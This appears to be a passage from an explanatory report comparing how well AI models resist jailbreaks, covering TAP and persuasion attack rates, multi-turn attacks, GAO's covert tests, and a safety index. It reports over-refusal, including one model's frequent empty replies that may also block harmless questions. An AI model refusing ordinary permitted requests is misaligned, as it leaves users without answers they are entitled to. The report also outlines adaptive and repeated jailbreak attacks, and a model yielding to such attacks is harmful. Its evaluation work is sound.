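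The fixed disguises had a success rate of at most 0.2%. The table shows the revised results for the two attacks that the researchers ran in full on all three models.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, only requests that got an answer | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, only requests that got an answer | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

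Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of these attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When the researchers left out the empty replies, Fable 5's advantage under TAP almost disappeared, and they concluded that it came mostly from declining to answer. An empty reply still counts as resistance, because it gives the attacker nothing. The comparison without empty replies is also uneven, because the models didn't answer the same requests, and Fable 5 may have answered mainly the milder ones.

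Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, particularly against persuasion. The researchers attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model than they used on its predecessor, so they trust the direction of the change more than its size. If the decline is real, a customer can't assume that an update is at least as safe as the version it replaces.

The absolute rates are also uncertain. The judges saw only replies that an earlier automated check had flagged, so they couldn't catch any harmful replies it had missed. People read only small samples. But the study left out the filters and monitoring of a full commercial service, which would probably have stopped some of the attacks and lowered the rates.

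These results are compatible with FAR.AI's. FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, a single fixed attack that works on most requests in a subject. The Italian study let two of its attacks adapt to each request and counted every success separately. Fable 5 could therefore produce 620 harmful replies in the Italian study even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks.

### Why refusing everything scores well

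If Fable 5 also returned empty replies to harmless questions, part of what makes it look safe would also keep ordinary users from getting answers. Refusing requests that a model should answer is called over-refusal. A test that contains only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, and gives the best possible score to a service that refuses everything.

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index in December 2026. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on related subjects that it answers (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the harms are severe.

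The weights affect how much the index discourages over-refusal. If refusals count for 70% of an ordinary weighted average, an assistant that refuses everything scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. One that refuses 90% of requests for the secret recipe and answers 95% of harmless baking questions scores 91.5. But one that refuses only 60% of recipe requests and answers 90% of the harmless questions scores 69, slightly less than the assistant that refuses everything. Anyone choosing a model should therefore look at the two rates as well as the combined score.

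The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it avoids most disputes about whether a model should refuse. Over-refusal may be more common on ambiguous requests, which this first version leaves out. The index also tests only common attack techniques, so a high score is limited evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. This reflects what an attacker can do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a gap between a closed model and an open one may therefore come from the filters instead of the models' training.

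### Low rates and persistent attackers

A low success rate applies only to the attacks, requests and number of attempts tested. Attackers can use other attacks and requests or make more attempts, and repetition alone can raise a low rate considerably.

Longer conversations also give attackers more opportunities. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. That figure and Gray Swan's 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra come from different models, requests and attacks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of extra turns. Measuring that effect would require testing the same model on the same requests with and without the extra turns. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) recommends reporting such paired results and having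 people review any model whose attack success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between the two conditions.

Attackers may also need only one success. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), testers took less than 12 hours on each service to obtain an attack plan that GAO considered feasible. Claude and ChatGPT come from the two developers whose models withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's tests a few months later. The model versions may have differed, and GAO's testers had a different task, since they needed only one plan from each service rather than a method that worked on most requests.

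An attacker who fails on one service can try another, so the capable model with the weakest safeguards matters more than the average model. Timm and colleagues give this as a reason to set a minimum standard for all developers.

The same differences in method affect comparisons with developers' own tests, which appear in the system cards they publish with new models. FAR.AI notes that developers usually describe safeguards in their own terms and compare a model with its predecessor. A fall from 4% to 2% on a developer's test may be real progress, but it doesn't show that the model is safer than a competitor with 3% on a different test. To compare such figures, a reader needs to know details such as the number of attempts, whether the filters were on, how the judge treated empty replies, and the model's settings. FAR.AI ran most models at a high level of reasoning, which generally makes them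 harder to jailbreak, so its results may understate the risk for customers who choose a faster setting.
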